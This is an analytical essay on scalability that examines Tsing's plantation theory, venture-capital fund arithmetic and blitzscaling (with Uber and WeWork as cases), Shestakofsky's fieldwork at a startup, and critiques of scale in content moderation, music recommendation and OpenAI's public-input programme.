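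Tsing's theory is also hard to test. She counts the spread of plantations as scalability at work. When enslaved people escaped and founded free communities, or fungi that had travelled on the cuttings ruined a field, she counts this as evidence that scalability is always incomplete. Both readings are reasonable, but together they leave hardly any outcome that could count against her. The theory becomes testable only if someone specifies beforehand what the framework is. If slavery was part of the plantation's framework, the framework broke when planters turned to hired labour. If the framework consisted of uniform cane and closely controlled workers, it survived into the Puerto Rico that Mintz knew. Tsing treats it as having survived, but does not explain why slavery should count as a replaceable part.

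### Whether factories came from plantations

Historians support some of the claim that plantations influenced factories. Mintz and the anthropologist Eric Wolf both treated colonial plantations as industrial enterprises that came before the factories of Europe. The estates had machinery, strict timekeeping and a large workforce under central control. They could have influenced the factories, but mill owners facing similar problems could also have reached similar solutions on their own. Tsing cites Mintz and Wolf for the link but doesn't identify an early mill owner who had run a plantation or wrote of copying one, which would be better evidence. Mintz treated the subject briefly. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought his chapter on sugar production was perhaps the least successful in the book, a quick trip over familiar ground, but was criticizing its depth more than its accuracy.

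The historian Caitlin Rosenthal, who has studied the question through account books, told Marketplace (2018) that plantation records in the American South were much more advanced than average practice in New England textile mills. In The Economic Historian's *Capitalism, Slavery, and Power over Price*, she explains that some slaveholders kept fuller records of how much each person produced because they didn't have to worry about workers quitting. In a free mill, a new worker might leave before a manager had collected enough figures to be useful.

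This supports Tsing's view that control over people made them easier to treat as interchangeable units. But Rosenthal says she found no simple path from slaveholders' paper forms to the modern spreadsheet. "This is not an origins story," she writes in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review. Businesspeople in several places were developing new methods at the same time. According to Harvard Magazine, she thinks plantations and free factories evolved together in a connected economy. Her evidence concerns record-keeping and dates from long after the early Brazilian estates, so it can't rule out that factory owners borrowed something else. Still, it fits shared development better than Tsing's statement that the plantation was the model.

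In the account books Rosenthal studied, slaveholders recorded the people they owned in great detail, as workers and as property, which complicates the idea that planters left slavery off the books. The figures omitted the harm to those people. Even a scrupulous bookkeeper could leave it out, because the estate never had to pay for it.

Much of Tsing's theory would hold even if the factory claim were wrong. Neither her definition of scalability nor her observation that somebody has to make the parts uniform depends on where factories came from. Her larger story, in which the plantation shaped the modern idea of progress, would be weaker.

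### Copies that cost almost nothing

Software fits Tsing's definition better than sugarcane did. The ten-millionth copy of a program is identical to the first and costs almost nothing to make. This uniformity comes from the way computers store information, so nobody had to clear land or cut people off from their families to get it. On the plantation, much of the violence went into making living things behave as if they were copies.

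Another difference is that a planter needed roughly twice as many people in the fields to double his output, so the harm grew with the harvest, whereas the cost of writing a program is fixed.

The analogy works better for what happens after the copying. Suppose a company sells a payroll program in a country whose tax rules it doesn't quite fit, and an accountant in each customer's office spends three hours a month correcting the payslips. With 2,000 customers, that is 6,000 hours a month, or about 40 full-time jobs. The company's accounts show a product that spread without changing. The work of making it fit grows with every new customer, but it is recorded in other people's accounts or not at all. This is close to Tsing's claim about unacknowledged work, and it helps explain why AI fairness researchers later took up her ideas.

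Yet the company could also correct the tax rules once and send the new version to everyone. Software is often as easy to distribute after a change as before it, so the company can grow without keeping the product the same. Kostakis, Lemos and Kouvara base a reply to Tsing on this possibility in *Another Scalability is Possible!*. They describe groups of small farmers who publish designs for tools online. Tzoumakers, a rural workshop in the mountains of northwestern Greece, takes designs from groups such as Farm Hack in the United States and L'Atelier Paysan in France, adapts them to local farms and materials, and publishes the results for others to use. The authors use the term "scaling wide" for this process, in which designs change as they spread.

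Two of the three authors take part in Tzoumakers, and they acknowledge its limits. The groups rely on volunteers, who can burn out, and on an energy-intensive internet that large companies mostly built. Most contributors to open hardware projects are white men from Europe and North America. Kostakis and colleagues present the approach as experimental, so it is too early to say that it could replace ordinary manufacturing. But the approach is a fair counterexample to the idea that a project must exclude local differences to spread.

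The plantation is also a limited guide to software. Europeans could not breed cane, so they had to make the land and the workers suit the plant. A company whose program fits badly can change the program or leave 2,000 accountants to correct the payslips by hand, and the history of sugar is no help in predicting which it will do.

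## How venture capital came to favour scalable companies, 1990s to 2019

A young software company usually spends more than it earns for years, and whoever funds it during that time can influence how it grows. Many of the best-known American technology companies got this funding from venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in exchange for shares. Venture capitalists look for companies that can become very large within a few years, mainly because of how they raise and repay the money they invest.

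### How a venture fund makes money

Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families commit money to a fund, and the partners of a venture firm decide where to invest it. A fund usually lasts about ten years, sometimes extended by a year or two. The partners buy shares in the early years and have to sell them before the fund ends. They typically charge an annual fee of about 2 percent of the fund and keep about 20 percent of any profit.

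Until 1979, managers of American pension funds worried that regulators would consider a stake in a risky young company imprudent. The Department of Labor then told them that such a stake could be acceptable as part of a diversified portfolio, and much more money became available for venture capital. In 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, venture capitalists invested roughly $100 billion in American startups. Three years later, after share prices had collapsed, they invested about a fifth as much.

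A venture fund usually earns its return by selling its shares, either to a larger company that buys the startup or on the stock market, rather than by collecting a share of yearly profits. Paul Graham (2012), a co-founder of Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies in batches, explains why in *Startup = Growth*. He points out that the owners of a private company can easily hide its profits, for example by buying overpriced parts from a supplier they also own, so an investor who relied on dividends would have to watch the books closely. If founders and investors are all waiting for the share price to rise, the founders can't enrich themselves without enriching the investors too.

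One such sale can return many times the original investment. In 1999 the venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia Capital each paid $12.5 million for a stake in Google. When Google listed on the stock market five years later, each stake was worth close to $2 billion, roughly 150 times what the firm had paid.

Few venture investments return many times the money put in. In *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*, the investor Seth Levine (2019) reports data that a venture firm, Correlation Ventures, gathered on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two-thirds failed to return the money invested, and only about 4 percent returned more than ten times as much. Many venture capitalists had talked as if a third of their investments would fail, a third would break even and a third would do well. At a 4 percent rate, a fund that picked 20 financings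 at random would have a 44 percent chance of getting no tenfold return.

### The arithmetic of a $100 million fund

Suppose a fund raises $100 million, aims to return $300 million, and spends $5 million on a 20 percent stake in each of 20 companies. The example ignores fees and dilution (an investor's percentage shrinks when a company issues shares to later investors).

If one company must supply the fund's whole return of $300 million, and the fund owns 20 percent of that company, the company has to be worth $1.5 billion. The same stake in a sound business worth $50 million yields only $10 million.

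| What becomes of the 20 companies | What the fund receives |
|---|---|
| All 20 are worth $50 million each | $200 million |
| 13 fail and 7 are worth $50 million each | $70 million |
| 13 fail, 6 are worth $50 million each and 1 is worth $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| 19 fail and 1 is worth $1.5 billion | $300 million |

A fund whose companies all became sound $50 million businesses would double its money but still miss its target. It could reach the target without one very large company if every company grew to $75 million, but by Correlation's figures about 13 of the 20 will lose money. Fees and dilution make the target harder to reach. If later share issues cut the fund's stake from 20 percent to 10, the single large company has to be worth $3 billion.

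The fund's deadline means that a company also has to grow quickly. Paying $5 million for a fifth of a company values it at $25 million, so it has to become 60 times as valuable to reach $1.5 billion. If the fund buys in its third year and sells in its tenth, the company's value has to rise by about 80 percent a year. Even a good business is of little use to the fund if it would take twenty years to reach that value.

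The same arithmetic can put investors and founders at odds. Imagine that a founder owns 40 percent of her company and a venture fund owns 20 percent. She can sell the company for $50 million or keep expanding, with a 10 percent chance that it reaches $1.5 billion and a 90 percent chance that it ends up worth nothing. The fund would get $10 million from the sale, but an average of $30 million from expansion. If it has 20 such companies, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The founder has only one company, so she might sensibly prefer a certain $20 million to a 10 percent chance of $600 million.

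### Growth as the definition of a startup

In his essay, Graham defines a startup as "a company designed to grow fast". A new barbershop isn't one, because it serves people in person and few will travel far for a haircut. He argues that to grow very large, a company must make something lots of people want and be able to reach all of them. Software that teaches Tibetan to Hungarian speakers can easily reach its customers, but there are few of them. Software that teaches English to Chinese speakers meets both conditions, though it will face fierce competition.

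He measures growth as a percentage per week. A founder who reports a hundred new customers every month is describing a falling growth rate, since a hundred is 10 percent of a thousand customers but only 1 percent of ten thousand. He considers 5 to 7 percent a week good for companies in Y Combinator's programme and 10 percent exceptional.

Small differences in weekly growth rate lead to large differences in revenue over a year. A company growing 1 percent a week multiplies its revenue by about 1.7 in a year, while 5 percent multiplies it by 12.6 and 7 percent by almost 34. In Graham's example, a company that earns $1,000 a month and grows 1 percent a week earns $7,900 a month after four years, less than a good programmer's salary in Silicon Valley. At 5 percent it earns $25 million a month. At 7 percent it would earn about $1.3 billion a month, so hardly any company can keep up that pace for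 four years. Graham expects growth to slow as a company approaches the limits of its market.

He advises founders to choose a weekly growth rate and base nearly every other decision on it, from hiring to new features. "Anything that gets you the growth you need is ipso facto right," he writes. He admits that this could in theory lead a company to keep improving a mediocre idea and miss a better one, but says that this never happens in practice. He offers no evidence for that, and it is hard to see how he could know, since nobody observes the ideas that founders never found.

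There is still a good argument for the advice. People seldom keep paying for something they don't want, so revenue growth tests a founder's beliefs about her product better than her own enthusiasm does. The test works less well if a company sells below cost, because the low price can attract customers who wouldn't pay what the product costs to provide. It also misses problems the product causes for others. For example, a company selling payroll software can meet its weekly target for a long time while leaving its customers' accountants to correct the payslips.

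Graham doesn't think every business should be a startup, and he says startups don't have to take venture capital. Profitable startups often take it anyway, because "raising money lets you choose your growth rate" and a slow company may lose its market to a faster one.

### How cheaper trials changed investing

In the 1990s, a new internet company had to buy its own servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Amazon Web Services, which opened in 2006, let companies rent a small amount of computing power and add more whenever they wanted. This made it cheaper to start a software company and to expand it.

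In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) studied how investors responded to cloud computing. According to an earlier summary of their research, nobody could easily rent hardware this way before 2006. They compared kinds of business that benefited greatly from the cloud with kinds that did not, before and after it arrived. They found an increase in "spray and pray" investing, in which investors give many startups a little money and little supervision, then abandon most of them.

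When testing an idea costs less, an investor can test more ideas and doesn't need to know beforehand which are good. If, hypothetically, each test costs $5 million, an investor with $5 million can test one idea. If the cost falls to $250,000, the investor can test 20 with the same money and save larger sums for whichever ones attract users.

The method suits products whose prospects become clear quickly. A team can test a photo-sharing app with users within weeks, while a new type of battery may need years of laboratory work before anyone knows if it will last. Ewens and colleagues found that the share of investment going to complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less, had fallen. Cheaper trials let more people start companies and also shifted investment towards software.

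### Thiel's power law and blitzscaling

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, based a rule for choosing companies on the skewed returns. In his book *Zero to One* (2014), he argued that venture returns follow a power law, with a few investments earning most of the total. He reported that his firm's 2005 fund had earned more from Facebook than from all its other investments combined. In a passage that Pfotenhauer and colleagues quote, he wrote that every company in a good portfolio "must have the potential to succeed at vast scale".

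Thiel advised investors to back only companies that could each repay the entire fund. In the example above, a company would need a plausible route to a value of $500 million to be considered, so the $50 million business would fail this test however well it was run.

The rule follows from the arithmetic if the skew exists among young companies in general. But investors also help to produce the skew. If they choose companies likely to either dominate their market or fail, urge them to spend heavily and stop funding those that grow slowly, more of these companies will fail and more will become very large than if the same founders had borrowed from patient lenders. Data on venture-backed companies alone can't show how much of the skew investors cause.

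Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh gave the accompanying strategy its name in *Blitzscaling* (2018). A company that blitzscales "prioritizes speed over efficiency", accepting waste and a real risk of collapse to dominate a market before its rivals do. Hoffman and Yeh divide a company's growth into stages by number of employees and name the stages after levels of social organization (family, tribe, village, city and nation).

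The case for speed depends largely on network effects, which occur when a service becomes more useful to each person as others join. A messaging app that all one's friends use is hard to replace with a better one that none of them use, so the first app to grow large may stay large. Speed is much less valuable without network effects, as some investors had learned in the 1990s, when the slogan was "get big fast". A shopper in Oakland gained nothing when Webvan, a grocery delivery company, opened a warehouse in Atlanta. Webvan began deliveries around San Francisco in June 1999, ordered about $1 billion worth of warehouses for 26 cities the next month, and was bankrupt by July 2001.

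### Uber and WeWork

Uber, which lets people order a car ride by phone, opened in San Francisco in 2010. It entered new cities with small local teams and often spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. According to its stock market prospectus, it operated in more than 700 cities and 63 countries at the end of 2018. Pfotenhauer and colleagues, who see Uber as a case of scaling first and asking questions later, gave figures of 900 cities and 85 countries in 2021. The figures may not be comparable, because the two sources may have used different definitions of a country where Uber operates.

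Uber had network effects, but mostly within each city. More drivers in Chicago shorten waits there, but not in Paris. Uber therefore had to build much of its network again in each new city, and local rivals could win. Its chief executive said in early 2016 that the company was losing more than $1 billion a year in China. That summer it handed over its Chinese business to its competitor Didi in return for a stake worth about $7 billion. It later made similar deals in Russia and Southeast Asia. Uber left these markets with valuable shares, but its dominance at home had not carried over to them.

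WeWork, founded in New York in 2010, took long leases on office buildings, refitted them and rented out desks and rooms, often by the month. The Japanese company SoftBank invested billions of dollars in WeWork from 2017 and valued it at $47 billion in January 2019. By that June, WeWork had 528 locations in 29 countries.

Both companies' prospectuses, which they published in 2019, gave revenue and operating losses for the previous three years.

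| Year | Uber: revenue | Uber: loss per dollar of revenue | WeWork: revenue | WeWork: loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $3.8 billion | $0.79 | $0.44 billion | $0.91 |
| 2017 | $7.9 billion | $0.51 | $0.89 billion | $1.05 |
| 2018 | $11.3 billion | $0.27 | $1.82 billion | $0.93 |

Uber lost about $3 billion in both 2016 and 2018, though its revenue nearly tripled between those years. WeWork quadrupled its revenue, but its losses grew about as fast. One reason for the difference is that Uber's drivers supplied their own cars and fuel, while WeWork had to lease and refit a building for every few hundred new customers. It had promised landlords about $47 billion in future rent, but its customers could leave at short notice.

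WeWork's managers argued that established locations made money and that the losses came from opening new ones. To support this, they reported an unusual measure of earnings, "community-adjusted EBITDA", which left out marketing, administration, and the cost of designing and developing sites. In 2017 WeWork earned $233 million by this measure but lost $933 million overall. Separating the cost of running buildings from the cost of opening new ones is reasonable, but a company that plans to keep expanding will have to pay both.

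Investors who read the prospectus in August 2019 were unconvinced. They also objected to the control that the chief executive, Adam Neumann, held through special shares with 20 votes each. Neumann resigned in September, and WeWork withdrew its listing. In October SoftBank rescued the company in a deal that valued it at about $8 billion. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Uber listed in May 2019 at a value of about $82 billion. It lost $8.6 billion from its operations that year, more than half of it because of share awards to employees, and made its first annual operating profit in 2023. Its early investors did extremely well, so the strategy can succeed financially. The share price doesn't show whether that success was worth the harm to taxi drivers, Uber's own drivers and the cities involved.

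### Inside a venture-backed startup

The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky joined a San Francisco startup in 2012 as an unpaid intern and stayed for 19 months, ending as its operations manager and director of customer support. Shestakofsky (2018) gives the company the pseudonym AllDone in *Working Algorithms*. Its website connected customers with local providers of services such as plumbing, maths tutoring and wedding photography. AllDone's founders wanted it to become the "Amazon for local services", and investors eventually valued it at more than $1 billion.

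On his first visit, he saw a few young men typing quietly in a converted loft, which seemed to confirm the power of software. About 20 people worked there. Another 200 worked from home in the Philippines and 10 around Las Vegas, nearly all as contractors.

AllDone's basic service was matching buyers with sellers, and people did this by hand. A contractor in the Philippines opened each request and deleted it if it looked fraudulent, for example if the buyer's name was given as Mickey Mouse. She then chose suitable sellers from a list, and the system notified them. Customers never learned that a person had arranged the introduction. As requests rose in the first half of 2012, the matching team grew from 30 people to 68. Other contractors wrote roughly 50,000 short descriptions of services a month to help the site appear in Google's results. People wrote these because Google penalized software-generated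 text.

The engineers could have automated some of this work. The head of engineering said that automating the background checks on sellers was "just not worth it because Team Philippines is so cheap". Contractors there earned about $2 an hour on average. The contractors also let engineers test ideas before writing any code. In one trial, they looked up 9,000 sellers by hand on the review site Yelp so that an engineer could see whether links to the reviews attracted buyers. The links made no significant difference, and he dropped the idea.

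The team in Las Vegas answered the phone. The engineers kept changing the site, and the team had to explain each change to sellers who had often just got used to the previous version. The team members were mostly middle-aged women without degrees, and Shestakofsky found them much more frustrated than the contractors in the Philippines, whose tasks changed less.

AllDone resembles the projects Tsing describes, which depend on unacknowledged work, except that AllDone paid for the work and its managers openly valued it. Many of the Filipino contractors also valued the jobs. Some had left night shifts in call centres or years of work abroad, and few resigned. In an anonymous company survey, the contractors rated AllDone 9.5 out of 10 as a place to recommend to a friend. Yet AllDone gave them no health coverage, paid nothing into their social security accounts and did not supply the proof of employment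 they needed to get credit. Office staff in San Francisco, including Shestakofsky, received stock options. He was told that his might be worth $1 million if the company reached a value of $1 billion. He therefore had a stake in the company he was studying, and he also managed some of its workers.

Shestakofsky traces AllDone's changes of direction to its search for money. After the first round of venture funding, managers concentrated on attracting users. They then turned to revenue, partly to win a second round. Once they had it, the new investors expected more formal management. "We have to think of venture-backed startups as financial assets," he said in Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital's Impact on Startups* (2024). In UC Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, he says that some workers who had been crucial to AllDone's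 success soon found that it had no place for them. He proposes public investment funds, and conditions on government grants that would make founders cap prices or share profits.

Shestakofsky (2025) argues more directly in a journal article that investors' priority on very fast growth shaped the work of all three teams. His evidence is detailed, and he saw many of the decisions being made. But he studied one company, whose founders had started it hoping to build a multibillion-dollar business. A similar website that grew on its own revenue might also have hired people in the Philippines at $2 an hour to save money.

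### What economists credit and criticize

Economists who study venture capital have generally judged it more favourably. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), by Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, reports that fewer than one in 200 new American firms raises venture capital, but that nearly half of the entrepreneurial companies that listed on American stock markets between 1995 and 2018 had raised it. At the end of 2019, these venture-backed companies accounted for about three-quarters of the group's market value and almost nine-tenths of its spending on research and development.

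Those figures show that venture capitalists backed many successful companies, but they may have picked those companies without helping them. Lerner and Samuel Kortum had earlier tried to separate picking from helping in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000). They used the 1979 change in the pension rules, which increased the supply of venture capital for reasons unrelated to the quality of new inventions. They estimated that venture capital amounted to less than 3 percent of corporate research spending between 1983 and 1992 but accounted for about 8 percent of industrial innovations, as measured by patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, and those years predate the web, but the result suggests that venture capital increased innovation rather than only going to companies that would have innovated anyway.

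Lerner and Nanda also see serious limits to venture capital: it suits only a narrow band of technologies, a small number of investors decide where much of the money goes, and venture firms have in recent years relaxed their supervision of the companies they fund. The narrow band of technologies matters most for scalability, because a technology that needs fifteen years of development, or that would benefit many people without producing a very valuable company, can be a poor investment for a venture fund however useful it is. Lerner and Nanda say that economists still know little about venture capital's overall effect on welfare.

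### Selecting fast growers and making them grow

Investors could favour scalable companies by choosing to fund them, or by pushing the companies they fund to expand. Either would produce a portfolio of fast-growing companies. A founder who wants a modest business can ignore investors who only choose which companies to fund, but if they also push for growth, she may take their money for one purpose and end up pursuing another.

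There is strong evidence that venture capitalists choose companies for their scalability. Paul Graham and Peter Thiel both openly describe and explain this preference, and the arithmetic of a venture fund gives investors a reason to act on it. The concentration of venture money in a few fields is also consistent with it.

Choosing scalable companies is easier than choosing the ones that will succeed. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with random ones. They replaced each investment with a random draw from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to contain very high results, and only slightly less likely to consist entirely of companies that raised no further money.

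The random draws all came from companies that had already attracted investors, so the study can't show whether venture capitalists are good at telling companies that can scale, like Google, from those that can't, like a barbershop. It also measures success by the size of a company's next funding round relative to the current one, because the data don't include returns. A company that raises nothing more within three years scores zero, whether or not it has closed. Knicker and colleagues acknowledge that some of these companies may have become able to support themselves.

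There is less evidence that investors push companies to grow. In *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (2012), Manju Puri and Rebecca Zarutskie matched companies that had venture capital with similar ones without it. The venture-backed companies grew larger, whether they succeeded or failed, but were no more profitable by the time they were sold, listed or closed. Pressure from investors could explain this, but so could investors picking more ambitious founders, since ambition doesn't appear in the records used for matching.

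Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend got round that problem in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016) by studying new airline routes that shortened the journey between investors and companies already in their portfolios. After a route opened, the companies produced more patents and were more likely to be sold or to list on the stock market. The investors had chosen these companies before the routes existed, so their involvement probably made a difference. But the study measures innovation and whether companies were sold or listed, and a company can do better on both without entering new countries.

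The best evidence that investors pushed companies to expand comes from individual cases. Adam Neumann, WeWork's co-founder, recounted that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had told him he was not crazy enough, and SoftBank then funded hundreds of new locations. But Neumann already wanted to expand, and his special shares gave him more votes than his investors had. Son may have encouraged him, but the billions of dollars SoftBank provided could have been encouragement enough. The relaxed supervision that worries Lerner and Nanda describes WeWork better than the idea that investors forced a reluctant founder to grow.

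Investors can also influence a company more subtly, before they fund it. AllDone's managers changed their priorities to suit investors they hoped to attract as well as those they already had. A founder who has read Graham may likewise plan for growth of 7 percent a week before she meets an investor. Researchers who began studying her company only when it received funding would see that she was already ambitious and attribute none of that ambition to investors.

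## The criticism of scale in technology, 2020 to 2025

Hanna and Park used the term "scale thinking" for a way of thinking that they believe shapes how people in the technology industry see the world, including which problems they consider worth solving. A founder who has learned it may plan for rapid growth before she has met an investor. Over the next five years, other researchers made related criticisms of social media, public policy and an attempt by OpenAI to consult the public. They often disagreed about whether the cause of the problems was size, the pursuit of growth, or something else that tends to accompany them.

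### Interchangeable workers and similar users

Hanna and Park attribute three tenets to scale thinking. The first is that scalability is morally good. A system that serves more people with fewer resources wastes less, and because waste seems wrong, a solution that can't grow comes to seem wrong too. The second is that designers must quantify a scalable system to show that it is growing and at what cost. The third is that designers make a system scalable by finding its core, measurable elements, working on those, and removing whatever looks inessential.

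Suppose a company delivers meals to old people. Its designers count deliveries and find that each one needs an address, an order and a driver. They also find that drivers spend ten minutes chatting at the door, and they put a stop to it. Deliveries per hour go up, but some customers may have signed up mainly for the chat.

According to Hanna and Park, scale thinking also requires work to come in interchangeable units. They compare these to shipping containers, which a port can handle without anyone knowing what is inside. Programmers use the word "container" for a standard package of software that runs in many environments, and the logo of Docker, which popularized such packages, is a whale carrying a stack of containers. Hanna and Park think software companies treat their teams in much the same way. In their view, each team turns design documents into code, and the company grows by adding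 teams. The comparison makes the idea clear, though a logo is weak evidence of how managers treat their staff.

Users have to be similar too, or at least differ only in ways the designers foresaw, because any other difference might require another version of the product. Hanna and Park take an example from Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Kandis, who owned a salon for Black customers in a mostly white college town, realized that the review site Yelp "told people that I did not exist". She had to go to great lengths to get listed. Yelp also invited customers to "check in" at a business on their phones, which worked for people who didn't mind announcing where they were, but many of her customers were reluctant because they already felt watched. These problems could arise without anyone at Yelp intending them.

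Hanna and Park argue from illustrations like these and present no systematic data. They don't show how common scale thinking is among engineers, or compare companies where it is widespread with companies where it isn't. Hanna worked at Google Research at the time, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

Hanna and Park's first tenet also calls for distinguishing two beliefs. An engineer can reasonably think it better for a good vaccine to reach a million people than a thousand, but would be wrong to think something good because it could reach a million people. Hanna and Park describe engineers moving from the first belief to the second. This is plausible, but finding out how many do so would take interviews or a survey.

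### A neighbourhood network that chose not to scale

As an alternative, Hanna and Park propose mutual aid, in which people take responsibility for caring for one another and try to change the conditions that left them in need. Their main example is Bed-Stuy Strong, a network that distributed food and money in the Bedford-Stuyvesant neighbourhood of Brooklyn during the COVID-19 pandemic. "We're not looking for a system that scales," its lead automation engineer, George Farcasiu, told a journalist in April 2020.

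Volunteers with technical skills built tools to help neighbours interact. The tools recorded differences between people, such as who was elderly, who had a weak immune system and who needed help immediately, so that volunteers could respond accordingly. The tools also had to allow for changing roles, because someone who donated money one week might need groceries the next.

Hanna and Park end with three questions for anyone designing a system through which people work together:

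- Does it centralize power, or distribute it between developers and users?
- Does it treat people's contributions as interchangeable or as uniquely essential?
- Does it give people ways to participate, and do these mobilize or demobilize them?

Bed-Stuy Strong does well on all three, but none of them covers how many people got food. Hanna and Park don't report how many households the network supplied or how many it had to turn away. They mention that many newer residents of the neighbourhood were financially secure and worked with technology. A network that depends on such people may be hardest to start in the neighbourhoods that need it most.

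Another of their examples counts against part of their argument. The Black Panther Party served free breakfasts to children, and Hanna and Park note that its programme offered the federal government a model for a national one. A federal pilot had already begun in 1966, three years before the Panthers served their first breakfast. Congress made the federal programme permanent in 1975, and it now feeds roughly 14 million children on a school day. It lacks the Panthers' politics, which Hanna and Park consider essential to mutual aid, but parents who mainly wanted their children to have breakfast might not mind.

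### Moderating billions of posts

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove or restrict. In an essay for Logic magazine, the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that very large platforms differ in kind from small ones. Their users belong to many separate communities, although managers may speak of them as a single "community".

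Gillespie argued in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020) that even if automated content moderation worked, "it is not clear that we should" use it. Companies usually justify automation by the number of posts, which is far too large for people to read. But if a company can't moderate its platform decently at its present size, one could also conclude that the platform is too big.

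A hypothetical example shows how moderation changes with size. Suppose that one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a program flags 99 percent of those posts but also 1 percent of the harmless ones. On a forum with 1,000 posts a day, it flags about 11, of which 10 are harmless, and a volunteer can check them in a few minutes. On a platform with a billion posts a day, it flags about 11 million, of which 10 million are harmless. If a moderator can check 500 a day, the company needs about 22,000 moderators.

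The error rate and the amount of checking per post are the same in both cases. But the volunteer probably knows the people on the forum and can tell a joke from a threat. The 22,000 moderators are strangers to nearly everyone whose posts they judge, and they have to follow written rules to reach similar decisions.

Better software would reduce the checking. *Ethical scaling for content moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023) reported that machine learning was severely limited in keeping up with hateful language online. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but software can't settle people's disagreements about what counts as hateful.

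*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports what people who work in content moderation say goes wrong. Lindsay Blackwell, who had worked for Facebook and Twitter, held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who had a combined 230 years of experience in moderation. They came from technology companies, universities and non-profit organizations, and nine had been moderators. In each workshop, the participants listed obstacles to moderating well at scale and voted on which mattered most. They then mapped how moderation works now, redrew the map as if there were no obstacles, and discussed what companies could do within one, five and ten years. Blackwell sorted the transcripts by theme.

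The participants agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. These aims can conflict. One participant mentioned an obscene word for women that is unacceptable in the United States but common in Australia. Applying one rule everywhere means either allowing a word that many people find misogynistic or imposing American norms on Australians, but taking context into account means giving up the single rule.

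The participants meant different things when they blamed scale. Some meant the number of posts, which leaves moderators too little time to consider each one. Others meant that companies set their rules globally, mostly in the United States and for people who often don't speak English. Others meant the pressure to grow. One participant called the whole problem a "negative externality of venture capital", meaning that the way investors fund companies harms everyone else. A former product manager at Facebook said that anything introduced there to reduce harm also reduced engagement, the measure of use that everyone at the company was trying to raise.

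These problems need different remedies. A company can hire more moderators to handle the number of posts and write separate rules for separate countries, but neither will help much if it promotes managers for increasing engagement. Matthew Katsaros, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter, thought money alone was not enough either. He pointed out that Facebook had spent billions of dollars and assigned tens of thousands of people to the work, and he wasn't sure anything had improved.

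Blackwell's participants knew the subject well, but she recruited many of them through existing relationships, and most were Western, white and highly educated. She acknowledges that workers in more precarious jobs, such as the outsourced moderators who review most posts, were largely missing. The workshops also opened with a question about obstacles to moderation at scale, which invited people to blame scale. Small forums can be badly moderated too, and if a forum's only moderator holds a grudge against a user, that user has nobody to appeal to. The study is good evidence of what experienced staff believe goes wrong, but without a comparison to smaller platforms, it can't show how much size contributes to those problems.

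### Whether care has to stay small

In *Care and Scale*, the anthropologist Seaver (2021) questioned the assumption, shared by many critics and many of the engineers they criticize, that an organization must choose between treating people with care and serving many of them. Seaver had spent several years among people who build music recommendation software.

In 2015 Seaver tried The Yams, a Brooklyn company whose staff chose music for customers by hand and texted them. So many people had signed up that he waited more than a week for his 20 songs, which came with a friendly 250-word note. When an engineer he knew joked that human intervention doesn't scale, the company saw the exchange and answered that it wasn't trying to scale. A few years later the company had closed the service, and a chatbot replied that nobody was around when Seaver texted to ask how things were.

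Brian Whitman, a co-founder of the music data company The Echo Nest, was tired of hearing that his work was uncaring because software did much of it. He drew a diagram with scale on one axis and care on the other. He put hand-picked playlists in the small, careful corner, software that judged songs by sound alone in the large, careless corner, and his own company in the large, careful corner. Whitman had no measurements behind the diagram and was promoting a business. Still, the diagram includes a corner for small, careless services, which people tend to forget when they treat care and scale as opposites.

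Seaver also found care in large services. At a company he calls Whisper, a woman named Ellie managed quality assurance and described herself as a "data gardener". She and her team watched for sudden jumps in artists' popularity scores, which might be errors, and checked whether new recommendations made sense to someone who knew the music. But they were caring for data, which did not help musicians whose income suffered because of streaming.

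Companies have a reason to keep quiet about such work, because people may take it as a sign that a product can't grow. Seaver concludes that whether a company looks scalable depends on where it draws its boundaries. For example, a company with a dozen engineers in California looks lean if the hundreds of people who label its data work for someone else.

The supposed trade-off between care and scale came up again when OpenAI tried to consult the public. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for people to help decide how its models should behave. OpenAI required each trial to include at least 500 participants and wanted processes that could run online, though it acknowledged that people might lose some benefits of meeting in person. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly read the call for proposals and the teams' reports, and spoke or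 wrote to members of several teams.

They found that most teams had got round the trade-off. One team, Common Ground, put people into video calls of three or four, with a chatbot to guide the conversation. The chatbot could be clumsy, but the participants mostly seemed to enjoy themselves and said they had learned something. An organizer can add more calls without making any of them bigger. Another team, Recursive Public, used language models to group people's statements by theme, while its Taiwanese partner treated such statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

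Moats and Ganguly found six assumptions in the programme, including the demand for scalability. The other five were that people should discuss a single general model, that one form of participation would suit everyone, that the process should produce abstract principles, that people should agree on these principles, and that participants should be statistically representative. Some teams departed from these assumptions. Ubuntu-AI, for example, worked with artists in Africa on an image generator that could credit and pay the artists whose work it used.

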